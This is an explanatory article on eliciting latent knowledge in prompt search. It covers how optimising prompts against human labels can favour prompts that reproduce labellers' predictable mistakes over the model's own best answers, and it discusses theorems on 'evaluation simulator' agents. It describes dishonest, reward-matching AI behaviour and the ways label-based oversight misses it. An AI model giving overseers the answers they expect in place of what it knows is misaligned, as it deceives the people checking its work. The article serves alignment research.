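# Searching for Prompts with Human Labels: When the Search Finds What People Believe Instead of What the Model Knows

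## What is prompt search, and what is it meant to draw out of a model?

Prompt search is a method for automatically choosing what to put before a question that a language model will answer. This can be a written instruction, a set of worked examples, or a string of numerical vectors that the model processes as if they were words. A program tries many candidates, scores each by how well the resulting answers agree with a set of labels, and keeps the best. The model's weights, the numbers set during training, do not change. Companies and researchers use prompt search to get better work out of a model that they cannot or would rather not retrain.

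In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked how to train a model to report what it knows about a situation that its trainers cannot check. Their setting did not involve prompts, but the same question arises in prompt search when people supply the labels. A search that rewards agreement with those labels might find a prompt that gets the model to give its own best answer, or one that gets it to give the answer a person would have given.

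### How a prompt changes the answer

A language model takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next piece of text. An answer is a series of these pieces. The computation uses the whole input, so the words before the question affect the answer too. Users want some of this influence, since a request for French tends to produce French, but some of it is accidental. *A Systematic Survey of Automatic Prompt Optimization Techniques* (Ramnath, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) lists the explanation of the task, the order of the material and the formatting style among the things that can make two prompts with much the same meaning perform differently.

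A wrong answer under one prompt therefore need not mean that the model lacks the right one. Suppose a model is asked what happens if you break a mirror, and it outputs "seven years of bad luck" because such sentences tend to end that way. Asked whether breaking a mirror really brings bad luck, the same model may output that this is a superstition. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) gives this example as an untested illustration. Latent knowledge is information that a model represents and can use but does not necessarily output when asked.

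In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) made a related idea measurable. For each factual question, they collected correct and incorrect answers, scored them with some function of the model, and calculated the fraction of correct–incorrect pairs in which the correct answer scored higher. External scores may use only the probabilities the model assigns to text, while internal scores may also use its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an output. They say a model has hidden knowledge if an internal score ranks the answers clearly better than every external score. They tested three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. A simple classifier trained on the activations did 40% better on average than the best external score, though the gap ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for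 Gemma.

One of their questions was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. Gemma put most of its probability on BMW, which makes an engine of the same name, and never produced "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 sampled answers. The classifier ranked "Volvo Buses" first. The researchers also showed a model candidate answers and asked whether each was true. Its replies separated right answers from wrong ones better than its probability of writing each answer did.

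A more recent experiment comes closer to prompt search because changing the prompt drew out the missing answers. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, gave a model of 0.6 billion parameters 1,200 logical conclusions, half of them valid and half made invalid by a single change of meaning, and asked for a YES or NO on each. The model always answered YES, so its accuracy was exactly 50%. Yet when a valid conclusion was paired with an invalid one, a classifier on the model's activations scored the valid one higher about 96% of the time. Adding four worked examples to the prompt raised the model's accuracy to about 81% without changing any weights.

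The model already leaned towards YES more strongly for valid conclusions than for spoiled ones, but it leaned so far towards YES on everything that it never answered NO. The worked examples removed the overall lean and mostly preserved the ranking. Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of the "hidden" knowledge in this test was present in the output probabilities but obscured by a badly placed threshold, and that only a small remainder required access to the activations. They also built a test with almost nothing to find, using mazes with paths too long for the model to track, and the classifier scored 0.58, where 0.5 is chance. Their models had at most 8 billion parameters and their tasks were synthetic, so the figures are a poor guide to the largest systems. The results do show that a model can encode an answer it does not give, and that a better prompt can sometimes recover it.

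### The search loop

Finding such a prompt by hand takes patience and luck, and prompt search replaces both with a score. Write p for a prompt, xᵢ for a question, yᵢ for its label, and M(p, xᵢ) for the answer the model gives to that question under that prompt. Let s be 1 when the answer matches the label and 0 when it does not. Over n labelled questions, the score of a prompt is

J(p) = (1/n) Σᵢ s(M(p, xᵢ), yᵢ)

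The search ranks candidate prompts by this number, called the search objective. In practice, s can also be a graded mark. No program can compute J for every possible prompt, because the number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length. The methods that Ramnath and colleagues survey therefore work in rounds. They start from one or more seed prompts, generate variants, score them on labelled questions, keep the promising ones and repeat until the score stops rising or a fixed number of rounds has passed.

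GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, is a current example, and researchers still compare newer methods with it, as in *Explore More, Validate Less* (2026). *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure, which in its basic form runs as follows.

1. The user supplies a seed prompt, often a single sentence, with a training set, a validation set and a limit on the number of runs. GEPA scores the seed on every validation question and puts it in a pool of candidates.
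2. GEPA picks a prompt from the pool.
3. It runs the model under that prompt on three training questions and records the reasoning, the answers, the scores and any written comments on what went wrong.
4. A language model receives this record along with the current prompt and writes a revised prompt. This step is called reflection.
5. GEPA runs the revised prompt on the same three questions. If the score has not improved, it drops the revision. Otherwise the revision joins the pool, and GEPA scores it on the whole validation set.
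6. The loop returns to step 2 until the budget runs out. GEPA then returns the prompt with the highest average score on the validation set.

The "Pareto" in the name refers to step 2. A search that always revises the current best prompt tends to get stuck, so GEPA records which candidates have the top score on each question and discards any candidate that another beats on every question. It then picks at random from the rest, favouring prompts that lead on many questions. On four tasks with Qwen3 8B, this rule gained 12.4 points over the unoptimised system, while always picking the best candidate gained 6.1.

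The prompts change a good deal during the search. Agrawal and colleagues applied GEPA to a system that answers questions by searching Wikipedia in several steps, using 150 labelled questions for training, 300 for validation and 300 for the final test. The seed prompt for one step was "Given the fields question, summary_1, produce the fields query." The final version is a long set of instructions that tells the model to look for documents the first search missed. It includes an example in which the first document is about the population of a small parish but the question concerns the whole region, so the next search should be for the region. With GPT-4.1 Mini, the system's test score rose from 38% to 69%.

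Some runs are much shorter. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) reconstructs one on a set of mathematics problems, where a one-line seed prompt scored 0.859 in validation. The first successful revision added a rule about putting the answer in a box and a preference for exact values over decimals, and scored 0.8675. The second added a convention for multiple-choice questions and some reminders about particular areas of mathematics, and scored 0.9185. On problems outside the search, the share of exactly correct answers rose from 85.2% to 90.8%. Many of the additions concern how the model states an answer rather than the mathematics, though this is a single run and another might have gone differently.

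In these cases the labels came from benchmarks with known answers, but in others they are people's opinions. According to GEPA's *use cases* page, Microsoft AI used the method to tune the prompt of a model that scores documents for inclusion in training data, with about 2,000 human labels as the standard. Human judgement can also enter through a grader's written explanations, which GEPA can pass to the reflection step. A human-checkable label is one that a person can supply or verify with the information and skill they have. The ELK problem arises with labels of this kind.

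### Instructions, examples and soft prompts

GEPA searches over written instructions. Other methods choose few-shot examples, which are answered questions placed before the real question for the model to follow. MIPROv2, GEPA's main rival in the comparison by Agrawal and colleagues, does both at once. For each step of a system, it proposed 18 instructions and 18 sets of examples built from the system's successful runs, then used a statistical model of past scores to decide which combinations to try next. On GPT-4.1 Mini, it gained an average of 5.6 points over six tasks, while GEPA gained 12.2. Examples can influence a model through more than their content. In the YES-or-NO experiment, four examples were enough to shift where the model drew the line between the two answers.

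A language model first converts each piece of text into a vector, which is a list of numbers. A soft prompt is a set of vectors that a program puts in front of the question and adjusts little by little to bring the model's answers closer to the labels. This requires access to the inside of the model, which commercial services seldom give. The resulting vectors need not correspond to any words, so people can't simply read them.

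All three methods freeze the model and use the same objective J(p). They differ only in what they allow as a prompt p.

### The diamond and the camera

Christiano and colleagues explain their problem using the example of a building called the SmartVault, which holds a diamond. Its sensors and moving parts are too complicated for the owner to operate, so an AI system operates them. The core of the system is a predictor, which takes the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge whether the predicted footage looks good, and the system searches for actions whose predicted footage they would approve.

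Some sequences of actions produce footage that looks good even though something has gone wrong. For example, someone might tamper with the camera so that it still shows a diamond on its pedestal after the diamond has left the building. The people watching see only the footage, but the predictor must somehow represent the tampering to predict that footage correctly, because the footage would have been different without it.

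The natural remedy is to ask the model, so the trainers attach a second component, the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They train it on people's answers. People can answer reliably only when they can tell what happened, so the training set consists of simple scenes, including some tampering attempts clumsy enough for anyone to spot. The trainers hope that a reporter that answers correctly in these scenes will also answer correctly in scenes nobody can follow, which is known as easy-to-hard generalisation.

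Two quite different reporters would pass the training. The direct translator translates what the predictor has inferred about the room into the terms of the question. If the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, the direct translator finds the points where the diamond is and checks whether they are on the pedestal. The human simulator uses little of this information. It predicts what a person would conclude from the footage and the actions, and gives that as its answer.

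In every training scene, the person can see what happened and reaches the true conclusion, so both reporters answer every training question correctly. When tampering is too subtle for a person to detect, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, but the human simulator answers that it is there.

Christiano and colleagues proposed this as a possible failure and had not observed it in a trained system. They model both the predictor and the person as Bayes nets, which are networks of variables linked by probabilities, and they grant that a real model would be messier. They wanted a training method that works even in the worst case, so they rejected any method for which they found one plausible counterexample. They count an answer as a failure only if the model understands the question, the answer is plainly wrong, and the model knows it is wrong. For example, a model might correctly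 predict the visible consequences of an event while denying that the event took place. The Alignment Research Center announced the work in *ARC's first technical report*, which describes the core difficulty as learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

### From reporters to prompts

In prompt search, the frozen language model takes the place of the predictor, and there is no separate reporter. The same model holds the information and gives the answer, and the prompt determines which of its possible ways of answering it uses. Searching over prompts does the job that training the reporter does in the vault. Unlike training, which can build a new reporter, a prompt can only bring out behaviour that the frozen model can already produce. Models that have learned from vast amounts of human writing may well be able to answer either with facts about the world or with what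 people believe, since that writing contains both.

Suppose a program calculates how many nights a hotel guest has stayed by taking the hours from noon on the day of arrival to noon on the day of departure, dividing by 24 and dropping any fraction. A reviewer reads the code, tries a few dates in June and finds nothing wrong. But if the clocks go forward in spring during a three-night stay, the stay lasts 71 hours instead of 72, and the code returns two. Now suppose a language model has noticed the error and also represents that a reviewer would probably miss it. Someone asks the model whether the code counts the nights correctly for every stay.

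Under a truth-reporting prompt, the model answers every question x with its own best answer, t(x), while under a human-belief prompt it gives the answer it expects from a person, h(x). "Truth-reporting prompt" and "human-belief prompt" are this reference's own labels for the counterparts of the direct translator and the human simulator, respectively. A disagreement case is a question on which the two answers differ, so that t(x) ≠ h(x). The question about the hotel code is a disagreement case because the model's best answer is no, but it expects a person to answer yes.

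These definitions concern the answers a prompt produces, not its wording. "Would a careful reviewer approve this code?" is openly about the reviewer's opinion, but a prompt that never mentions reviewers could produce the same answers, and so could a soft prompt with no words. "Truth" here means only the best answer the model can give, t(x), which may be wrong. If the model has also missed the problem with the clocks, then t(x) and h(x) are both yes and both wrong. The question is then not a disagreement case, and the model has no latent knowledge of the bug for any prompt to draw out.

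## Why can a prompt that reports human belief score as well as one that reports the truth?

A prompt search scores each prompt by how well the model's answers match human labels, and it has no other access to the truth. A prompt that leads the model to predict the labels well will therefore score well, even if some labels are wrong. Whether a prompt that reports the truth scores as well depends on how often people mislabel questions and whether the model can predict their mistakes.

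### What the search objective rewards

The score J(p) is an average over the labelled questions that happen to be available. It estimates a more general quantity, which Agrawal and colleagues define as the expected score on a question drawn at random from the task, where a metric compares each answer with stored information such as a reference answer. If the reference answers are human labels and an exact match counts as 1, the expected score is the probability that the model's answer agrees with the label:

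A(p) = Pr[M(p, x) = y]

Here x is a random question of the kind that people label, and y is its label. Under the human-belief prompt the model's answer is h(x), and under the truth-reporting prompt it is t(x). Subtracting one score from the other gives the human-belief prompt's lead:

A(human-belief) − A(truth-reporting) = Pr[h(x) = y] − Pr[t(x) = y]

The lead is the probability that the model predicts the label correctly minus the probability that its own best answer matches the label. The true answer is not in this formula, so it affects the score only by influencing which labels people give.

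Questions on which t(x) and h(x) are the same add equally to both terms and cancel out, so only disagreement cases affect the lead. On a yes/no question, exactly one of two different answers must match the label. If disagreement cases make up a share d of the labelled questions, and the label matches h(x) in a share q of them, the lead is

d(2q − 1)

The human-belief prompt scores higher than the truthful prompt if the label matches h(x) in more than half of the disagreement cases, and lower if it matches in fewer than half. If the labelled questions include no disagreement cases, d is zero and the two prompts tie.

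### When the labels are right

Suppose people label only questions they can settle and make no mistakes, and the model represents them as making none. The model's best guess at the label is then also its best guess at the truth, so t(x) equals h(x) on every labelled question. The model may still get some questions wrong, but it gets the same ones wrong under both prompts, so the prompts score the same no matter how many labels of this kind people add.

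The direct translator and the human simulator tie for the same reason. Christiano and colleagues note that the two have the same loss, the penalty that training tries to reduce, if people never make mistakes. An earlier post, *a naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, describes the same tie for an AI that learns both to make money for its owner and to answer questions such as why Alice just wired $1,000 to the owner's account.

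The tie depends on the model accurately predicting what its labellers believe. Suppose it predicts that a reviewer will miss the fault in the hotel code, but the reviewer tests a stay in late March and finds it. The label is then "no", which matches t(x) and not h(x), so the truth-reporting prompt gains a point. The truth-reporting prompt can therefore score higher when the model underestimates its labellers, but a model that has learned a great deal about people can't be relied on to make that mistake.

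### When the labels contain predictable mistakes

If the reviewer misses the fault, the label is "yes". The model's best answer is "no", so the truth-reporting prompt loses the point and the human-belief prompt gains it. Every mistake the model can foresee has this effect. Christiano and colleagues observe that because people produced the labels, simulating a person is in some sense the correct way to reproduce them, and that training will favor the human simulator if people ever err. They say that avoiding this entirely would require labels with no systematic error.

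Random slips are less harmful. Suppose labellers press the wrong button on a random 5% of questions. A prompt whose answers would have agreed with 95% of their intended labels now agrees with 90.5%, since most slips turn a match into a mismatch and a few do the opposite. In general, if the slip rate is ε, an agreement rate of a becomes

ε + (1 − 2ε)a

If labelers slip at random with probability ε, the gap between the two prompts' scores is multiplied by 1 − 2ε. As long as ε is below one half, these slips can shrink a gap but can't create or reverse one.

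Labels can also be predictable for reasons other than error. In a comment on *a naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, one reader pointed out that free-text questions usually have many correct answers, and that the AI has to pick the wording a person would use. Under an exact-match score, a correct answer worded differently from the label counts as wrong, so predicting the labeller's habits raises a model's score even if every label is true. Yes/no questions avoid this problem, which is one reason to use them in a worked example.

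### The running example

In a simple hypothetical case, a set of yes/no questions contains two kinds. People always answer the ordinary questions correctly. They always answer the misleading questions, which make up a share b of the total, incorrectly because appearances deceive them. On each kind of question, the model's answers are true 95% of the time under the truth-reporting prompt and match the human answer 95% of the time under the human-belief prompt.

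The human-belief prompt therefore agrees with 95% of the labels whatever the value of b. The truth-reporting prompt agrees with 95% of the labels on ordinary questions. On misleading questions the label is false, so it agrees only when the model is mistaken, which is 5% of the time. Its overall agreement is

0.95(1 − b) + 0.05b = 0.95 − 0.90b

and the human-belief prompt's lead is 0.90b. If b is 0, both prompts score 0.95. If b is 0.10, the truth-reporting prompt scores 0.86 against 0.95, and a search that compares the two will usually keep the one that reproduces people's mistakes.

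The formula for disagreement cases gives the same result. Suppose the model's misses under one prompt are independent of its misses under the other. When b is 0.10, the prompts give different answers on 17.6% of the questions. The label matches only the human-belief prompt on 13.3% of all questions and only the truth-reporting prompt on 4.3%, so the human-belief prompt leads by 9 points.

Now suppose the user takes the chosen prompt and applies it to harder questions, of which 40% are misleading. This is a natural thing to do, since the questions people can't check are the ones for which they most need the model. The truth-reporting prompt still gives true answers 95% of the time. The human-belief prompt gives true answers on 95% of the ordinary questions and on only 5% of the misleading ones:

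0.95 × 0.60 + 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.59

Two prompts that differ by 36 points in accuracy can therefore tie on the labelled questions, or the less accurate one can score 9 points higher.

The usual safeguard in prompt search does not reveal this problem. Agrawal and colleagues define the aim as good performance on held-out questions, which the search has not used. This guards against a prompt that has picked up quirks of a small sample. But if the same people label the held-out questions, they will make the same kinds of mistakes there. If they had also labelled the harder questions, the human-belief prompt would have agreed with 95% of their labels and the truth-reporting prompt with 59%. The test would wrongly rank the human-belief prompt higher, and adding more questions would only make that ranking more statistically certain.

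A real search can also find prompts between truth-reporting and human belief. Suppose that under some prompt the model gives its own best answer except on a share c of the misleading questions, where it matches people's answer 95% of the time. Its agreement with the labels is 0.95 − 0.90b(1 − c), which rises steadily with c. With b at 0.10, a prompt with c at 0.5 scores 0.905, and its accuracy on the later questions is 0.77. A search that makes small revisions can therefore move from truth-reporting to human belief in steps that each raise the score.

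### How much of the difference shows up in 200 labels?

These figures are averages over an unlimited supply of questions, and a search has only a sample. With few labels, luck may put either prompt ahead. The standard error of the gap measures how much the gap typically varies from one sample of n labels to another. If the misses under the two prompts are independent, it is

√([0.95 × 0.05 + a(1 − a)] / n), where a = 0.95 − 0.90b

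For 200 labels, this gives the following results, with the chances in the last column calculated by a normal approximation.

| Misleading share b | Truth-reporting prompt | Human-belief prompt | Expected gap | Standard error | Chance that the human-belief prompt scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.0% | 95.0% | 0 points | 2.2 points | 45% |
| 0.01 | 94.1% | 95.0% | 0.9 points | 2.3 points | 61% |
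| 0.02 | 93.2% | 95.0% | 1.8 points | 2.4 points | 74% |
| 0.05 | 90.5% | 95.0% | 4.5 points | 2.6 points | 95% |
| 0.10 | 86.0% | 95.0% | 9.0 points | 2.9 points | over 99% |

In the top row, each prompt has a 45% chance of scoring higher, and the two tie in the remaining 9% or so of samples.

By the common rule that a difference should be at least twice its standard error, a gap measured on 200 labels must be about 5.4 points, or 11 questions, to stand out from noise. A misleading share of about 6% produces a gap that large. The 9-point gap is well above this threshold, while the gaps at misleading shares of 1% and 2% are well within the noise. But GEPA keeps the top-scoring prompt however small its margin, so even a 2% share of misleading questions would put the human-belief prompt ahead in about three samples out of four.

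More labels make the human-belief prompt more likely to score higher if some questions are misleading. The expected gap in the number of matches grows in proportion to n, but the noise in that gap grows only with the square root of n. With 2,000 labels, about as many as Microsoft AI used in the case described above, the chance that the human-belief prompt scores higher rises from 74% to 99% when 2% of questions are misleading, and from 61% to 89% when 1% are. If none are misleading, extra labels don't favour either prompt.

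The assumption that the two prompts' misses are independent matters when b is small. If the model lacks the information to answer an ordinary question, it will probably miss it under both prompts. If both prompts miss exactly the same ordinary questions, those misses add no noise to the comparison, and one or two misleading questions can decide which prompt scores higher. With a 1% share and 200 labels, the human-belief prompt would then score higher about 84% of the time instead of 61%.

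Very rare mistakes may not appear in the sample. If one question in 1,000 misleads people, there is an 82% chance that a random set of 200 contains no such question, and the two prompts tie again. At one in 100, the chance is 13%. With a small, carefully checked set of labels, a user might therefore see only a tie, and the search could still choose the human-belief prompt.

### Which case matters more?

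Christiano and colleagues mention a disagreement about where the main difficulty lies. They cite the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was tentatively optimistic about dealing with faulty data in current machine learning but expected trouble with sufficiently powerful systems. He worried that the best possible classifier of the labels will always take into account the person who supplied them. On this view, the central problem is the case where reporting human belief scores higher than reporting the truth, since a sufficiently capable predictor will find any mistakes in the labels.

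Christiano and colleagues focus on the tie rather than on errors in the data. They think people could plausibly reduce or tolerate errors in several ways, whereas a training method could still learn the human simulator from perfect data. They also argue that progress on the tie would help with errors, because a method that favours the honest reporter when the data are perfect should still favour it when the data are slightly imperfect.

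The running example shows how large that allowance would be. Suppose some feature of the search adds 0.01 to the truth-reporting prompt's score. This breaks the tie in that prompt's favour, and it still outweighs the human-belief prompt's lead of 0.90b as long as the misleading share b is below about 1.1%. At a share of 10%, the feature would have to add more than 0.09. The order in which Christiano and colleagues take the problems therefore makes sense if the labels are already good. If the labels contain many predictable mistakes, a modest preference for honesty would not change the result.

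### Two theorems about learning from an evaluator

In June 2026, researchers published a preprint with a theorem for each case. They model the situation as a kind of Bayes net, with one variable for the agent's answer and another for its reward. An evaluator, not necessarily a person, forms a best guess about each question and rewards the agent if its answer matches that guess.

An honest agent gives the answer it considers most probable, which corresponds to t(x). An evaluation simulator gives the answer the evaluator believes, which corresponds to h(x). The researchers call an agent robustly capable on the training situations if its way of answering earns the highest expected reward available in every one of them.

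According to one theorem, if an evaluator makes learnable mistakes, every robustly capable agent is dishonest and is an evaluation simulator. An evaluator makes learnable mistakes if, on some training question, the best guess at what the evaluator will think differs from the best guess at the truth, given everything the agent can observe. In this report's terms, this means that the labelled questions include a disagreement case where we can expect the label to match h(x).

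The agent earns its reward by matching the evaluator, so the best policy on that question is to give the evaluator's answer. A robustly capable agent follows the best policy. Under the theorem's conditions, it also has an accurate model of the world, so the answer it gives is not the one it believes. The theorem extends the result at b = 0.10, where the prompt that reports human belief outscores the one that reports the truth, from two prompts to every possible way of answering.

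The other theorem covers an evaluator who makes no mistakes during training but would make some later. The researchers illustrate it with an agent that learns to judge whether code is correct. An engineer labels all the training examples correctly. Later the agent has to judge code with faults too subtle for the engineer to detect, as in the hotel example.

The proof compares a rule that rewards the agent for the answer most likely to be true with one that rewards it for the answer the engineer believes. Both rules favour exactly the same behaviour on the training examples. An agent that always follows the engineer's belief therefore gets the best possible training score under either rule, as an honest agent does, but it gives wrong answers about the subtle faults. The theorem's conclusion is that a training strategy which is indifferent between robustly capable agents may output this agent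 instead of an honest one.

Here, a training strategy is indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it may produce either. It may still tend strongly and consistently to produce one of them, as long as the developers have no grounds for ruling out the other. By contrast, a strategy that keeps training until the agent reaches some level of capability is not indifferent between an agent that reaches that level and one that does not.

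By this definition, a procedure may output any agent that does perfectly in training. The theorem's main claim is that the evaluation simulator is one such agent, so the procedure may output it, and correct labels alone cannot exclude it.

"May output" is also much weaker than "will output", because the theorem gives no probability. A procedure that produced an honest agent 999 times in 1,000 would be consistent with the theorem, and so would one that almost always produced a simulator. The theorem rules out a guarantee of honesty based only on the agent's performance in training. How often the failure would occur depends on what else favours one kind of agent over the other, which perfect labels don't determine.

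### What carries over to prompt search

Some of the assumptions fit prompt search well. The search ranks prompts by the answers they produce, which is the kind of feedback the theorems concern. A user who knows only that two prompts have equal scores is also indifferent between them in the sense the theorems require. GEPA's seed prompt and revision method may well make one prompt more likely, but the user can't rule out the other without knowing how.

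The theorem on learnable mistakes also assumes that the agent's answer affects nothing except its reward. That holds if people write the labels in advance, but it can fail if they grade the answers after reading them, because a persuasive answer may change what the grader believes. A search might then reward prompts whose answers persuade graders, and neither t(x) nor h(x) describes such answers.

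Both theorems assume that the agent and the developers describe the world with the same variables, so that each question means the same to both. This assumption seems harmless for the hotel code, but it is less safe if a question uses human concepts that don't correspond neatly to anything the model represents.

The main difference is that the theorem on learnable mistakes applies to agents that do as well as any agent could, whereas a prompt search can only choose from what a frozen model does in response to some prompt. There may be no prompt that makes the model predict people accurately. In the running example with b at 0.10, the truth-reporting prompt agrees with 86% of the labels. If the best available imitation of people agrees with only 85%, the truth-reporting prompt wins despite the mistakes in the labels. For imitation to win, the model must also be able to predict those mistakes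 from what it already represents and what the prompt adds. An agent in training can learn about its evaluator from thousands of rewards, but a frozen model can learn about it only from the text, examples or vectors it is given.

The search's limited range can also exclude prompts that report the truth. If it contains no prompt that elicits the model's best answers, the search may have no truthful alternative to the prompt that reports human belief.

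There may also be prompts that match people's mistakes on the labelled questions without imitating people in general. Suppose several labels in a set of code reviews overlook daylight saving clock changes, and the search finds an instruction to treat every day as 24 hours long. The model would then agree with the mistaken labels but might still report other faults that a reviewer would miss. The proof about learnable mistakes shows only that the model answers dishonestly in the training situations, so it does not rule out such a prompt. This prompt could score the same on the labelled questions as one that defers to human belief on everything.

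## When both prompts fit the labels, which one will the search find?

If a truth-reporting prompt and a human-belief prompt score the same on the labels, the result depends on which prompts the program proposes, how many there are of each kind, and where the search starts. It also depends on whether the search objective includes a regulariser, a term that favours some prompts over others that fit the labels equally well.

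GEPA drops any revision that fails to raise the score on three training questions, so the starting prompt can affect which prompt the search finds. Suppose the seed prompt is truth-reporting and the labels are all correct. A revision that only turns it into a human-belief prompt leaves the score unchanged, so GEPA drops it. GEPA can keep the change only if the same revision also raises the score in another way, such as by improving the format of the answers. Likewise, if the seed reports human belief, GEPA drops a revision that only makes it truth-reporting.

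The search is also more likely to return a human-belief prompt when more of the candidates are of that kind. Suppose a search ends with eight human-belief prompts and two truth-reporting ones, each matching 95% of the labels on average, and their misses are independent. Each of the ten is equally likely to score highest on a given sample of labels, so the search returns a human-belief prompt 80% of the time. If prompts of the same kind tend to miss the same questions, their scores rise and fall together, and the larger group has less of an advantage.

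### A prior over prompts

Bayesian statistics offers a way to put these influences into one formula. A prior, P(p), gives the probability of each prompt before anyone looks at the labels. The posterior gives its probability afterwards:

log P(p | labels) = log P(p) + Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | p, xᵢ) + constant

Here P(yᵢ | p, xᵢ) is the probability that the model assigns to the label yᵢ when given the prompt p and the question xᵢ, so the sum measures how well the prompt fits the labels. If two prompts fit equally well, their sums are equal and only their priors differ.

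Suppose the log prior is −12 for "Answer correctly" and −20 for a longer request to give the reviewer's verdict. The short instruction is then e⁸, or about 3,000, times as probable, so a search for the single most probable prompt will return it. A search that samples prompts from the posterior will instead draw each kind in proportion to its total probability. If the request for the reviewer's verdict has 3,000 wordings, each with a log prior of −20, the search is about equally likely to draw either kind.

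A prior like this decides ties, but a few mistaken labels can outweigh it. Suppose that under each prompt the model puts 95% of its probability on the answer it gives. Each label that matches the human-belief prompt and contradicts the truth-reporting one then raises the human-belief prompt's score by log(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9, relative to the other's. Three such labels are enough to overcome the difference of 8.

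GEPA has no explicit prior, but the way it proposes prompts has much the same effect. The model that writes the revisions produces some kinds of instruction often and others almost never, and the search can't return a prompt that was never proposed.

### Readable prompts

Some methods use the prior to make prompts readable. *BayesPrompt* (Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues, 2026) searches for questions that make a model give a chosen answer. If the search scores questions only by the probability of that answer, it tends to find strings of word fragments, symbols and mixed languages. *BayesPrompt* therefore adds to the score the log probability that a language model assigns to the question's text, which is low for gibberish.

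Their method starts from a question drafted by a second model, which they trained to generate questions from answers. It then proposes replacing, inserting or deleting small pieces of text. After correcting for how likely it was to propose an edit, it always accepts one that makes the question and answer jointly more probable, and sometimes accepts one that makes them less probable. Over many steps, this draws samples from the posterior instead of searching for a single best prompt. In a test on 371 questions with a model of about 1 billion parameters, an automated judge compared prompts from four methods and rated this method's the most plausible in 329 cases.

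The experiment also gives direct evidence that the starting point matters. One of the rival methods used the same prior but began from random text, and its prompts were mostly gibberish. When it began from the second model's drafts, its prompts were much more fluent, even with the same objective.

A prior based on ordinary text ranks prompts by how likely people are to write them, which has little to do with whether they ask for the truth. "Answer correctly" and "Answer as the reviewer would" are both good English. In the BayesPrompt experiment, one target answer was Sebastian Vettel, whom the dataset lists as the winner of the 2018 French Grand Prix, though Lewis Hamilton won that race. The search still found a readable prompt that produced Vettel's name by asking for an opinion, "who the most professional racing driver is in the current century". Nando Tezoh and colleagues fitted one answer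 at a time, so their results don't show which kind of prompt would win on a labelled set.

*Toward Human Readable Prompt Tuning* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper, used labelled sets to search for fluent prompts for classification tasks and examined what the effective ones had in common. The effective prompts were related to the topic and corrected the model's prior lean towards some labels. A human-belief prompt can do both just as well as a truth-reporting one.

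### Selecting a behaviour or building one

In the original ELK setting, gradient descent trains the reporter by adjusting its weights step by step to reduce its errors. Christiano and colleagues say it is not obvious whether this would produce the direct translator or the human simulator. They find it plausible at first sight that translation would be more natural to learn, since the predictor has already inferred what is happening.

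A written prompt adds no weights to the frozen model. Which behaviour the search finds therefore depends less on how hard each one is to learn from the labels than on whether the model already has it and how many prompts bring it out.

Genewein, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, treat the prompt as evidence about which source the text comes from. They trained small networks on sequences of flips from coins whose bias varied at random, then looked for a prefix that would make a network predict flips from a coin with a bias of 0.2. In theory, a long enough string of flips in the right proportion will do this, because training covered that coin. But no prefix gave the best possible predictions for a target that was equally likely to be a coin with bias 0.2 or one with bias 0.8, although changing the weights could. Evidence strong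 enough to move the network away from its starting assumptions tended to point to a single coin.

The same reasoning applies to worked examples. Imagine that the model's training text came from only two kinds of writer, those who state the facts and those who state what a typical reviewer believes. After some examples, the odds that the text comes from the second kind are

new odds = old odds × P(examples | reviewer's belief) / P(examples | facts)

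If reviewers get every example right, the fraction is close to 1 and the odds barely change from what they were after training. Adding more examples that reviewers label correctly will not help. Large models only approximate this ideal, and Genewein and colleagues list limited data and imperfect training among the reasons they may depart from it.

Soft prompts complicate the claim that a prompt only selects, because the search can adjust their numbers much as training adjusts weights. Prefix tuning, a related method described in *Probing via Prompting* (2022), gives the search more room to do this because it learns vectors directly for the network's internal layers, which the network can use when processing later text. In the coin experiments, a soft prefix of six vectors did better than the best string of six flips, and soft prompts could even turn an untrained network into a good predictor.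 A long search over soft prompts may therefore build some of the behaviour it finds, which would make it more like training a reporter.

### Reasons to expect human belief

The simplest reason is that language models first learn by predicting text that people wrote, much of which states what its writers believed. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose in *The Persona Selection Model* that this early training teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that later training draws out and refines one of them, the Assistant. If so, a prompt might bring out a different character with more ordinary beliefs. They say in *The persona selection model*, a forum copy of the post, that they are unsure how complete this account is.

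Some evidence supports it. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) reports that models without the later training reproduce many of the false facts and faulty methods typical of people, though usually less often than people do. A model can reproduce common misconceptions without simulating a person in detail, because its training text contains them many times. It has less text from which to learn a mistake like a reviewer's failure to think about clock changes, because few people write down what they have overlooked.

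Small changes to a persona can also have large effects. *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 27 tasks with prompts that included irrelevant details about the persona, such as a name or a favourite colour. Some of these details cut accuracy by almost 30 percentage points. The result doesn't show that the new errors were ones people make, so it is stronger evidence that irrelevant details can change a model's answers than that prompts drift towards human belief.

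### Reasons to expect the model's own answer

Developers train assistants to answer questions directly and well, so a plain question or a short instruction may already bring out the model's best answer. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) tested something close to this. The paper inferred a model's underlying belief about each case from many of its responses, then measured how much of that belief's predictive power could be recovered by asking for a probability once. Asking once recovered over 90% for the best models and much less for weak ones. This is good evidence that a direct question draws out what guides the model's other answers. But the answers would agree just as well if they all reflected the same human misconception.

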